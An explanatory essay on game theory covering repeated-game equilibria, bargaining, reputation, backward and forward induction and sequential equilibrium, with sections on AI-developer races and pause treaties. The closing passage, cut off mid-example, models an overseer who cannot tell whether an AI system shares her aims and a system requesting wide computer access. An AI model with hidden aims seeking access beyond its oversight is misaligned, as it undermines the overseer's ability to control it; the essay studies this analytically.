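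| | Help | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Harm** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player does better by helping, no matter what the other does, and mutual help is the best outcome for both. But a player who helps while the other harms gets 0, so the minimax payoff is 0. If the players are patient enough, any average payoff above 0 is possible in equilibrium, including the payoff from harming each other in almost half the rounds.

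Sustaining such an outcome takes care, because a player who punishes by harming gets −2 per round while the culprit gets 0. To make the punisher follow through, the players would need a longer punishment for failing to punish, an even longer one for failing to impose that, and so on. Earlier theorems without discounting relied on this kind of escalation. It fails with discounting, because distant rounds count for so little that even an endless punishment does only limited damage.

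Fudenberg and Maskin avoid the escalation by having both players punish at once. After any departure from the original pattern, each player holds the other to the minimax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then they return to the pattern. If either departs from the punishment, it restarts. In the example, both players harm during the punishment. A player who helped instead would get 0 for that round rather than −1, but would delay the return to better payoffs. If the punishment is the right length, it is severe enough to deter the first departure and short enough that both players prefer to complete it.

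With three or more players, mutual punishment may be impossible, since the actions that hold down one player's payoff need not hold down another's. Instead, the other players punish the culprit for a while and are then rewarded with a slightly higher average payoff. This requires payoffs that can vary independently, so that the punishers can be rewarded without also rewarding the culprit. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin where payoffs cannot vary this way, three players each pick one of two options, and all get 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Any two could hold the third to 0 by picking different options, but they would also get 0 and could never be compensated separately. As a result, no subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are.

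The theorems imply that subgame perfection is a weak specification for designing agents that will deal with each other indefinitely, because cooperation, exploitation and mutual harm can all meet it. Agents can also fail by preparing for different equilibria. If Ana uses permanent retaliation and Ben always defects, each strategy belongs to some subgame-perfect equilibrium, but the two do not form one together. Ana gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round. The designer has to choose an equilibrium on other grounds and give the agents reason to expect the same one.

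*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) also objects that predictions depend on common knowledge of the exact discount factor, δ. Everyone must know δ, know that everyone knows it, and so on. The paper therefore accepts only strategies that remain optimal for all high discount factors. Permanent retaliation meets this requirement, but so do permanent defection and the pattern in which Ana exploits Ben. Designers who don't know δ precisely can use the requirement to discard strategies that are optimal only for particular high values of δ, but they can't use it to identify the cooperative ones.

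### Bargaining with a single equilibrium

A game with no fixed end can also have just one subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses a game in which two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, they swap roles in the next round, and this continues until someone accepts. If both have discount factor δ, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the other player accepts immediately.

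Let *x* be the proposer's share of the pie. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round, which is worth δ*x* now, so the proposer has to offer exactly δ*x*. Then 1 − *x* = δ*x*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + δ). The first proposer gets two thirds of the pie when δ = 0.5 and about 53% when δ = 0.9.

To see that there is no other equilibrium, let *M* and *m* be the largest and smallest shares a proposer gets in any equilibrium. A responder never accepts less than δ*m*, so *M* ≤ 1 − δ*m*. A responder always accepts more than δ*M*, so *m* ≥ 1 − δ*M*. Putting the second inequality into the first gives *M* ≤ 1/(1 + δ), and the reverse substitution gives *m* ≥ 1/(1 + δ). Since *m* ≤ *M*, both equal 1/(1 + δ).

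When the discount factors differ, the first proposer gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is the proposer's discount factor and δ₂ is the other player's. A proposer with δ₁ = 0.9 facing δ₂ = 0.8 gets about 71%, but only about 36% if the numbers are reversed, so patience can matter more than moving first. Rubinstein also considers players who lose a fixed amount for each round of delay. The first proposer then gets the whole pie if they lose less per round than the other player, but only the other player's per-round loss if they lose more.

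The result depends on nothing else happening while the players disagree. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the players play a separate game in every round that ends without an agreement. If they are patient enough, there can again be many equilibria, including some with wasteful delay, even though both players are fully rational and have perfect information.

### Forgiveness and accidents

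The single-deviation test changes one player's action at a time, so it doesn't cover changes the players might make together. After a defection under permanent retaliation, each player receives 1 in every later round. Both would rather resume cooperating and receive 3, and if they can talk, they may well agree to do so. But a player who expects to be forgiven has no reason to fear retaliation, so the cooperation that depended on that fear fails.

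In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is better for every player than another. Permanent retaliation fails this test because both players would do better by going back to cooperation than by continuing to defect.

A punishment can survive renegotiation if it benefits the injured player. Suppose that after Ana defects, she must cooperate for one round while Ben defects, and then both return to cooperation. If she refuses, she owes the same penance in the next round. Ben gets 5 during the penance and 3 afterwards, so he does not gain by forgiving her early. Defecting gives Ana 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and then 3, so she is deterred if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. Once she owes the penance, she prefers performing it to delaying it if δ is at least 1/3. The strategies therefore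 form a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3. The equilibrium is also weakly renegotiation-proof, because Ana would gain from skipping the penance but Ben would lose.

Permanent defection also passes Farrell and Maskin's weak test, because it has only one continuation and nothing to compare it with. Their stronger test also compares each continuation with those of other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibria. Permanent defection fails this test when δ is at least 2/3, because cooperation backed by penance is better for both players.

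Accidents give another reason to prefer short punishments. Suppose each player independently has a 1% chance in every round of doing the opposite of what they intended, whether that means defecting instead of cooperating or the reverse. The probability that two cooperating players get through 100 rounds without a mistake is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Under permanent retaliation, that is the chance that cooperation is still intact. On average, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds. The table compares four responses to a defection, with the required δ calculated as if there were no mistakes:

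| Response to a defection | Subgame-perfect if | Weakly renegotiation-proof | Long-run share of rounds with mutual cooperation, with 1% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect for ever | δ ≥ 1/2 | No | Almost none |
| Both defect for two rounds | δ ≥ 0.62 | No | About 94% |
| The defector does one round of penance | δ ≥ 2/3 | Yes | About 96% |
| Tit for tat | Never | – | 25% |

Tit for tat does badly because one mistake sets off alternating defections that last until another mistake interrupts them. In the long run, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare mistakes are. The more forgiving responses recover quickly but require somewhat more patient players.

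Penance also requires the players to agree about who defected. If Ben wrongly believes that Ana defected, he will defect and expect her to cooperate, but she will see his defection as unprovoked. Mistakes of observation can therefore be harder to repair than mistakes of action.

### Races and treaties between AI developers

Several recent papers apply these ideas to AI companies and governments. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) describes mutual restraint on frontier AI as the rational choice for each state. In a repeated game, whether restraint is rational depends on how patient the states are, how reliably they detect violations, whether they would actually retaliate, and which equilibrium each expects the other to play.

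In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) tries to prove that companies and states developing artificial general intelligence can cooperate in every round of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The proof sketch relies on Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem, which applies when players face the same game in every round and observe every action. The theorem does not cover Young's model, in which capabilities and shared knowledge accumulate, new developers arrive at random, and an audit catches a defector only 80% of the time.

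Cooperation can survive imperfect detection. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the players discover a defection with probability *q* and respond with permanent retaliation. The defector gains 2 now and, if caught, loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation then requires δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*). With *q* = 0.8, the threshold is about 0.56, compared with 0.5 with certain detection. But if auditors visit a developer in only one round out of five, *q* falls to 0.16 and the threshold rises to about 0.86. Young's conditions for cooperation do not include the detection rate.

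The sketch also presents two inequalities for the required patience as equivalent. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs, one gives δ ≥ 1/2 and the other gives δ ≥ 1, because it includes only one round of punishment. Another condition in the theorem would make the payoff during punishment higher than the payoff from defecting. This is probably a sign error, since the paper describes the same quantity as a loss. Cooperation may be possible in some version of this model, but Young has not proved it.

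In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) include the changing state in their model. Two AI firms each continuously choose a development speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between those limits. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can pace, advancing together at speed *g*, or race at speed 1.

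Suppose the risk is a constant ρ per unit of time whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) if both firms race than if both pace, so both firms prefer mutual pacing when ρ is at least that large. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α. When ρ is between these two values, mutual pacing and mutual racing are both Markov perfect equilibria, meaning subgame-perfect equilibria in which actions depend only on the current state. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, this range is 0.5 to 1. If both firms are racing in that range, neither can bring about mutual pacing by slowing down alone, although both would be better off.

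When racing is an equilibrium from every state, the firms can use it as a permanent punishment. Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent pacing is then a subgame-perfect outcome exactly when both firms prefer it to permanent racing. The result needs no further condition such as δ ≥ 1/2, because each firm sees the other's progress continuously and can respond before the other gains anything from a head start.

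That requirement returns when progress is hidden. If a firm's internal models become visible only after a lag, the firm can build a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above, a constant risk of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows pacing only if the lag is shorter than about 0.61 units of time. A firm that raced in secret for that long would multiply its profit by about 1.8 once it deployed its lead. They suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models could shorten the lag.

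A related model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds distrust. When firms learn too slowly that a rival has decided to stop, in some equilibria neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm also thinks its rival is probably a type that never stops, this happens in every equilibrium.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause treaty between a leading country and a follower, but not as a repeated game. A successful secret advance is decisive, so there are no later rounds in which to punish it. The deterrent is the chance of detection while the other country still has time to restart its own programme.

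In Gan's main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is credible. A country gains nothing by cheating if the probability of timely detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. This is the formula for permanent retaliation, with the probability of detection in place of δ. Deterrence at that level gives little protection, because an attempt to cheat would still succeed about 68% of the time.

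The treaty weakens as computing power grows during the pause, because a secret programme could catch up faster. The time available to respond to cheating by the follower falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Inspections therefore have to become more frequent, and after month 18.9 they cost more than the treaty is worth to either country. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, cooperation is never possible at the original monitoring cost. These dates come from payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. They also depend on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself, although in the same calibration the leader would still reach the most advanced systems first.

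Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in Gan's model even when cooperation is possible, because it is rational for each state to match what it expects from the other, whether restraint or racing.

Gan also assumes that every report of cheating is true. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which treats lasting cooperation in AI development as a hypothesis, leaves false alarms as an open problem. If two countries were each inspected monthly, each inspection had a 1% chance of a false alarm, and any alarm restarted the race, a 36-month pause would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting to the end.

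## What players must believe after an unexpected move

Backward induction predicts later play by assuming that players will choose rationally from then on. At an off-path history, someone has already made a move that this reasoning rules out. The next player must decide how to interpret that move, and subgame perfection requires them to keep expecting rational play.

The difficulty already appears in a centipede game with three moves:

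```
Ana ── pass ── Ben ── pass ── Ana ── pass ── (0.80, 3.20)
 │              │              │
take           take           take
 │              │              │
(0.40, 0.10)   (0.20, 0.80)   (1.60, 0.40)
```

Ana takes immediately under backward induction. Suppose she passes instead. Ben then does better by passing if he thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that she will pass again, by the same calculation as in the four-move game. The argument for Ben to take depends on Ana being rational at the third move, but he has just seen her make a move that, by the same argument, a rational player would not make.

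If Ana thinks his doubts are likely enough to make him pass, she does better by passing herself. Passing, which looked irrational, could then be rational because it causes those doubts.

### The chain-store paradox

Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, described a case in which the theory's advice is harder to accept. A chain has branches in 20 towns, and each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, and each sees everything that happened before. The payoffs in each town are:

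| | Entrant | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Entrant enters, chain accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, chain fights | 0 | 0 |

In the last town, fighting lowers the chain's payoff by 2 and there is nobody left to deter, so the chain would accommodate and the competitor enters. Nothing that happens in town 19 can change this, so the chain would accommodate there too, and so on back to the first town. All 20 competitors enter, and the chain's total payoff is 40.

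Fighting early seems intuitively sensible. Compared with accommodating, each fight lowers the chain's payoff by 2, but each competitor that stays out as a result raises it by 3. If the chain fought in the first five towns, deterred the next twelve competitors and accommodated the last three, it would get 66. To follow the theory, a competitor that had seen five fights in a row would have to be as confident as the first one was that the chain would accommodate it.

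Selten found it disturbing that game-theoretic reasoning conflicts with plausible play. He saw the same conflict in the prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, and he thought that explaining human behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality.

### Treating later moves as uncertain

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in 1944 that rules of rational behaviour must allow for irrational conduct by others. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, built a method on that idea. He asked people to choose between a guaranteed sum and letting a second player decide. The second player could give them a million dollars and keep one dollar, or leave both of them with nothing. Anyone sure that the second player would prefer a dollar to nothing would refuse any guaranteed sum below a million. People always said they would accept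 less, even when Rosenthal described the second player as very sensible.

He concluded that players should treat each other's later moves like chance events, assign a probability to every choice, and then use backward induction. Other players might make mistakes, decide that a full analysis is not worth the effort, or have a different view of what is rational.

Small doubts can grow as the calculation moves backwards. In a longer centipede game, Rosenthal supposes that players choose the better of two actions with probability 0.5 + 0.4*D*, up to a maximum of 1, where *D* is the difference in expected payoff. At the last move, taking is better by 1, so the chance of a pass is 10%. One move earlier, taking is worth 8 and passing 7.3, so the chance is 22%. One move before that, the values are 9 and about 8.66, and the chance is about 36%. Further back, passing becomes the better action, and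 it becomes certain before the calculation reaches the first move.

The same thing can happen in the chain-store game. If the last competitor thinks the chain might fight, it expects to gain less by entering. Fighting in town 19 might then keep that competitor out, which would offset part of the cost of the fight and make the chain more likely to fight there. This reasoning also applies to earlier towns, so the chance of a fight can deter a large share of the competitors.

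Rosenthal gives no general rule for finding the probabilities and calls this a major gap in his proposal. Doubt also grows only if the players know roughly how the others form their estimates. Still, his examples show that players can calculate by backward induction without reaching the backward induction outcome, which also requires near-certainty about later moves.

### Can rationality be common knowledge?

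Binmore raised an objection in 1987 that does not depend on people being fallible. He argued that even rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward induction strategies after someone had departed from the expected path. Others, including Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny, argued that the assumptions behind the theory undermine themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* sets out their argument for a three-move centipede game. Four assumptions are enough to make Ana take immediately:

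1. Both players are rational.
2. Ben knows that Ana is rational.
3. Ana knows that Ben is rational.
4. Ana knows that Ben knows that she is rational.

A rational Ana would take at the third move. Ben knows this, so he would take at the second. Ana knows that too, so she takes at the first.

Now suppose that Ben also knows what Ana knows. He can then work out that she will take immediately and that he will never move. If she passes, something he thought he knew was false. Rationality therefore cannot still be common knowledge at Ben's move, even though that common knowledge was supposed to explain what he would do there. Reny argued that common knowledge of rationality is consistent throughout a game only if the equilibrium path passes through every history, which happens only in trivial games.

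In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul blame paradoxes of this kind on confusing assumptions with conclusions. To check that taking is best for Ana, we have to ask what would happen if she passed, and we cannot do that while assuming that she behaves as the theory predicts. Dropping that assumption removes the contradiction, but it does not tell us what Ben would believe.

Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if rationality is common knowledge at the start of a game of perfect information, play reaches the backward induction outcome. His proof covers finite games in which no player gets the same payoff from two different endings. If Ana passes, the assumption of common knowledge was false, so Ben can't use the theorem to choose his move.

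In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) later proved that Ana takes at the first move, without assuming anything about how players would behave at moves they never reach. The proof assumes common knowledge at the start that players will choose rationally at the moves they do reach. If the latest move that play could reach under this assumption were not the first, some player must have passed just before it. That player would have known that the other was about to take, because the game could go no further than the next move. Taking first would have paid more, so passing would have been irrational. Play therefore cannot go past the first move.

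Aumann's weaker assumption does not guarantee the backward induction outcome in every game. In the centipede game, it answers the objection that the prediction about Ana depends on an incoherent account of Ben, but it does not address Binmore's question about Ben's response to an unexpected move.

### "If this point were reached"

At a 1998 round table, Aumann stated a theorem that common knowledge of "substantive" rationality implies backward induction, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker stated a theorem that it does not. Players are substantively rational if, at each history where they might move, they would choose rationally if play were to reach it. Halpern argues in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* that both theorems are correct because Aumann and Stalnaker interpreted "if play were to reach it" differently.

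He illustrates the difference with a game in which both players want to get to the end:

```
Ana ── go on ── Ben ── go on ── Ana ── go on ── (3, 3)
 │               │               │
stop            stop            stop
 │               │               │
(2, 2)          (1, 1)          (0, 0)
```

Under backward induction, both players go on at every move. Suppose instead that Ana plans to stop immediately but would go on if she got a second move, and that Ben plans to stop. Each knows the other's plan at the start. Ana's plan is rational, because going on would give her 1 instead of 2. Whether Ben's plan is rational depends on which beliefs we use to judge it.

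Aumann judges Ben's plan by what Ben knows at the start. Ben knows that Ana would go on at the last move, so stopping would give him 1 when he could get 3 by going on. His plan to stop is therefore irrational, so this case is not an exception to Aumann's theorem.

Stalnaker uses the beliefs Ben would hold if Ana had actually gone on. Ben had been sure that she would stop, so he would have to revise his view of her, and he might no longer trust her to make the sensible choice at the end. If he thought the probability that she would stop there was above two thirds, he would do better to stop on his own turn. Both players are then rational in Stalnaker's sense, and this is common knowledge, but each gets 2 rather than 3.

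Halpern captures Aumann's and Stalnaker's theorems in one formal model. Aumann judges every choice against a single state of knowledge, while Stalnaker lets that state change with the history. Stalnaker's reading is more useful for predicting what Ben would do after a real surprise, because Ben would act on the beliefs he had at that point. Binmore also came to accept a version of Aumann's claim, arguing in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012) that it can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

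In these models, players cannot know something false, but they can be certain of it. Dekel and Gul think it most natural to assume common certainty of rationality, and they describe exactly which plans this rules out: first, every plan that is never better than some other plan and sometimes worse; then, repeatedly, only plans that are worse than some alternative whatever the other player does.

In the three-move centipede game, this removes only Ana's plan to pass twice. Ben's plan to pass remains because he may be certain that Ana will take immediately, in which case his plan doesn't affect his payoff. If she passes instead, he may come to believe that she will pass again. Ana can foresee this and pass at the start. Common certainty of rationality therefore does not guarantee that the game ends at the first move.

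### Knowing only about the future

Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, show that the theory needs less than common knowledge. It is enough for each player to be rational and to know that those who move later are rational and have the same kind of knowledge about those who move after them. They call this forward knowledge of rationality. In the three-move centipede game, it means that:

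- Ana is rational at the third move;
- Ben is rational at the second move and knows that Ana will be rational at the third;
- Ana is rational at the first move and knows both of these things.

Ben does not have to believe that Ana's earlier pass was rational, so her pass does not contradict anything he is supposed to know.

Balkenborg and Winter prove that forward knowledge of rationality is also necessary, in the sense that any condition about the players' rationality and knowledge that guarantees backward induction in every game with the same order of moves must imply it. If backward induction fails, the first player either is irrational or does not know whether everyone will be rational later.

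Their proof gives every move to a different player, which they do not consider a serious restriction. But Ana makes two of the three moves in this centipede game, and the chain makes every decision about whether to fight. Forward knowledge requires Ben to be as sure of Ana's next move after her surprising pass as he was before it, and the last competitor to expect accommodation even after 19 fights. Ignoring one strange move may be sensible, but it is much harder to defend ignoring 19 moves of the same kind by the same player.

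### Surprises as mistakes

Selten's stricter 1975 concept, perfect equilibrium, gives players a reason to ignore surprises. Suppose that at every move, each available action has at least a small chance of happening by mistake, and that mistakes at different moves are independent. Players know this and choose the best strategies they can. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of the equilibria of such games as the chance of mistakes shrinks to zero. It is usually called "trembling-hand perfect" because the players act as if their hands might slip.

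Every history now has some chance of occurring, so Ben can explain Ana's pass as a mistake. If she passes by mistake 1% of the time, she has a 1% chance of passing again at the third move. This is well below one in seven, so he takes.

Allowing for mistakes also rules out empty threats that subgame perfection permits, such as the threat to fight in the entry game when the incumbent cannot see whether the entrant has come in. If the entrant comes in by mistake with probability ε, planning to accommodate earns the incumbent 2ε more on average than planning to fight. The incumbent therefore accommodates however small ε is, so "Stay out, Fight" is not a perfect equilibrium. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) takes a related approach, requiring an equilibrium to state what players would believe at every point where they might move.

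The weak point of this explanation is its assumption that mistakes are independent. Suppose the chain fights by mistake 1% of the time, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that it always fights on purpose. After three fights, the two explanations are equally likely, since 0.01³ is one in a million. After four, deliberate fighting is 100 times as likely as a run of mistakes. Competitors who could believe only in mistakes would have to ignore this evidence.

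### Reputation

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson therefore add the suspicion to variations on Selten's game. Competitors think there is a small chance that the chain is "tough", meaning that it always fights. An ordinary chain, with Selten's payoffs, may then fight to look tough. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published a companion article in the same journal issue.

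Suppose a chain faces one competitor in each of two towns, and the chance that the chain is tough is 0.3. A competitor gets 1 if it stays out, 2 if it enters and the chain accommodates it, and 0 if it enters and the chain fights. It therefore stays out when the chance of a fight is above one half. In the second town, an ordinary chain has no reason to fight, so the second competitor stays out only if it thinks the chain is more likely than not to be tough.

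Suppose the first competitor enters. An ordinary chain loses 2 by fighting and gains 3 if the fight keeps the second competitor out. In equilibrium, it cannot always fight, because the second competitor would then learn nothing from a fight, its suspicion would stay at 0.3, and it would enter anyway. The ordinary chain also cannot always accommodate, because only a tough chain would then fight, and an ordinary chain could keep the second competitor out by fighting once.

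In equilibrium, the ordinary chain randomises. It fights with probability 3/7, which makes the total chance of a fight

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

By Bayes' rule, a chain that fights is tough with probability 0.3/0.6 = 1/2, so the second competitor is indifferent between entering and staying out. It stays out with probability 2/3 after a fight, so the chain's expected gain from fighting is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the cost of fighting.

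The first competitor faces a 60% chance of a fight and stays out, even though it is 70% sure that the chain is ordinary. Having seen no fight, the second still puts the chance of a tough chain at 30%, and it enters. The ordinary chain gets 5 + 2 = 7, compared with 4 if everyone knew it was ordinary.

With more towns, less suspicion is needed. The last competitor stays out if the chance of a tough chain is above 1/2, and the one before it if the chance is above 1/4. Each earlier town halves the threshold again, so with *n* competitors left, the next one stays out if the chance is above (1/2)ⁿ. With 20 towns, the results are:

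| Initial chance that the chain is tough | Competitors that stay out at the start | Ordinary chain's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 40 |
| One in a million | 1 | 43 |
| 1% | 14 | 82 |

In the last case, there are no fights in the first 14 towns. The ordinary chain's threat to fight there is credible because one peaceful response would reveal that it is ordinary, and every later competitor would then enter. Once six competitors remain, the threat is no longer credible in every town. The next competitor enters, and from then on the ordinary chain does no better on average than it would by accommodating everyone.

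This makes early fighting rational without assuming that the chain is confused. It also shows that Selten's result is fragile, since a one-in-a-million doubt is enough to change the first competitor's decision. But the effect depends on which unusual type people suspect. If competitors thought the chain might be one that always accommodates, they would all still enter. As Balkenborg and Winter note, slightly different games of this sort can have equilibria that pass the strictest tests and still look nothing like backward induction. To predict behaviour from reputation, an analyst needs evidence about what the players suspect.

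### Forward induction

A surprising move may also be deliberate. Van Damme describes forward induction as the idea that players should, whenever possible, interpret past actions as parts of a plan that was sensible as a whole. Players using backward induction consider only the rest of the game.

Suppose Ana can take a payoff of 2, which leaves Ben with 0, or play a game in which she and Ben choose left or right at the same time. If both choose left, she gets 3 and he gets 1. If both choose right, she gets 1 and he gets 3. If they choose differently, both get 0.

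In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, Ana accepts the 2 because both players would choose right if she played. This is subgame perfect because both choosing right is an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. But if Ana did play, Ben would have to believe that she gave up 2 to get 1. By forward induction, he would instead conclude that she will choose left, the only choice that could give her more than 2, and he would choose left too. Ana can therefore play and get 3. Forward induction rules out the first equilibrium and leaves the other subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which Ana plays and both choose left.

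In other games, it contradicts backward induction about what a player should do. Consider:

```
Ana ── go on ── Ben ── go on ── Ana ── go on ── Ben ── go on ── (5, 3)
 │               │               │               │
stop            stop            stop            stop
 │               │               │               │
(3, 0)          (1, 2)          (2, 1)          (0, 4)
```

At the last move, Ben would stop and get 4 rather than 3. Ana would therefore stop at the third move, Ben at the second and Ana at the first. If Ana instead goes on at the first move, she gives up 3, and stopping at her next move would give her only 2. Her move makes sense only if she plans to go on again and hopes that Ben will go on at the last move, which would give her 5. She is wrong about him, but he can profit from her error by going on, expecting her to do the same, and then stopping at the last move with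 4. If he followed backward induction, he would stop immediately and get only 2.

If Ana expects Ben to be rational at the last move, she still does best by stopping at the first, so both lines of reasoning predict the same outcome. The same is true of any finite game with perfect information in which no player is indifferent between two endings, when forward induction is formalised in a standard way called extensive-form rationalisability. The two lines of reasoning differ on what Ben should do if he unexpectedly gets to move. If Ana's first move was a slip and Ben continues because he thinks it was part of a plan, she will stop at her next move and he will get 1.

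## Hidden aims, hidden moves and the off-switch game

When Ana unexpectedly went on, Ben had to guess her reasons, but he knew what she had done and what each outcome was worth to her. Players often don't know one or both of these things. For example, a person overseeing an AI system may not know what the system is trying to achieve.

Hidden aims weaken subgame perfection in the same way as hidden moves, by leaving few subgames. Game theorists represent an unknown aim as a chance move at the start of the game that sets one player's payoffs and is seen only by that player. The other players cannot tell which result occurred, so no smaller subgame can start until they have all made their last moves. In the chain-store game with a possibly tough chain, the only subgames apart from the whole game are the chain's own decisions in the last town. If an uninformed player always moves last, the whole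 game is the only subgame, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame-perfect.

### Redrawing a game

How many subgames a game has can also depend on how the analyst draws it. In an example from van Damme, Ana can leave, which gives both players 2, or stay. If she stays, she and Ben choose at the same time:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, *x* |

The choice after Ana stays is a subgame. Top is better for her whatever Ben does, so Ben expects her to choose Top and chooses Left. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, Ana stays and the payoffs are (3, 1).

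Now let Ana make a single choice between leaving, staying with Top and staying with Bottom, while Ben chooses Left or Right without hearing whether she left:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Stay, Top** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Stay, Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, *x* |

The players have the same options and payoffs as before. Ben has lost one piece of information, but it matters only if Ana has stayed, since he gets 2 from either action if she has left. But the whole game is now the only subgame, so "Leave, Right" is subgame-perfect. Ana gets 2 by leaving and would get at most 1 by staying, and Ben gains nothing by switching to Left. Two analysts could therefore model the same situation and disagree about whether Ben's threat to choose Right is acceptable.

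### Beliefs at every decision

Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium does not rely on subgames. It applies to information sets, the sets of histories that a player cannot tell apart when it is their turn to move. An equilibrium consists of a set of strategies *s* and a system of beliefs μ, which gives the probability of each history in every information set. It has to meet two requirements:

1. At every information set *I*, the player who moves there cannot do better with another strategy, given the beliefs and the other players' strategies: *u*ᵢ(*s* | *I*, μ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ | *I*, μ) for every alternative *r*ᵢ.
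2. The beliefs are consistent with the strategies. Some sequence of strategies approaches *s*, gives every action a positive probability, and produces beliefs by Bayes' rule that approach μ.

The second requirement resembles Selten's use of small mistakes in perfect equilibrium, but the strategies in the sequence are used only to derive beliefs and do not have to be optimal. Every finite game has at least one sequential equilibrium, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame-perfect.

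A third way of drawing van Damme's game shows what explicit beliefs add. Ana again chooses among Leave, Top and Bottom, but Ben moves only if she stays, so he knows that she has stayed but not whether she chose Top or Bottom. His decision therefore does not start a subgame, and "Leave, Right" is still subgame-perfect. If he assigns Bottom probability β, Left is worth 1 to him and Right is worth β*x*. When *x* is below 1, Left is better whatever he believes, so sequential equilibrium excludes his threat to play Right. When *x* is 3, Right is at least as good as Left if β is 1/3 or more. Sequential equilibrium allows Ben to hold such a belief because Ana never stays in this equilibrium, so it does not exclude the threat.

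| How the analyst draws the game | "Leave, Right" is subgame-perfect | "Leave, Right" is sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Ana stays or leaves, then both choose | No | No |
| Ana makes one choice, and Ben learns whether she stayed | Yes | Only if *x* is at least 1 |
| Ana makes one choice, and Ben learns nothing | Yes | Yes |

Sequential equilibrium therefore depends less on how the game is drawn, but it still depends on it. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, goes further by assuming that players make serious mistakes much more rarely than minor ones. Bottom is always worse for Ana than Top, so Ben has to treat her staying as a sign that she chose Top, and he chooses Left in all three versions. According to van Damme, for any proper equilibrium of a table, every tree with that table has a sequential equilibrium with the same outcome.

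Economists often use a looser concept, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because constructing a suitable sequence of strategies can be hard. It keeps the first requirement, but in the version van Damme describes, beliefs have to follow from Bayes' rule only at information sets that the strategies reach with positive probability. Elsewhere they can be anything, so the definition can allow equilibria that subgame perfection excludes. In the first drawing, with *x* = 3, suppose Ana leaves and would choose Top if she stayed, while Ben plans to choose Right because he believes that she would choose Bottom. His belief contradicts her strategy, but the definition accepts it because it concerns an event of probability zero. Stricter versions rule this out by also applying Bayes' rule inside subgames that the players never reach.

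There is no agreed rule for what players should believe after events of probability zero. Kreps and Wilson suggested that a surprised player thinks of another set of strategies that everyone might have been using and derives beliefs from it. Kreps and Garey Ramey later showed that some games have no equilibrium whose beliefs fit both this idea and the formal definition. Van Damme faults the idea because, if Ben now thinks that Ana has been following a different strategy, he has no reason to expect her to return to the original one.

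Some authors add that a player who has assigned zero probability to a possibility should never reconsider it. Under this rule, an overseer who became certain that an AI system shared her aims would have to remain certain whatever the system did next. Van Damme does not find the rule compelling, and in some games no Nash equilibrium satisfies it.

### An overseer who does not know a system's aims

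Suppose an overseer thinks that an AI system shares her aims with probability 0.9. The system can work with limited access to her computers or request wide access, which she can approve or refuse:

| | Payoff to the system | Payoff to the overseer if it shares her aims | Payoff to the overseer if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wide access, approved | 2 | 3 | −7 |
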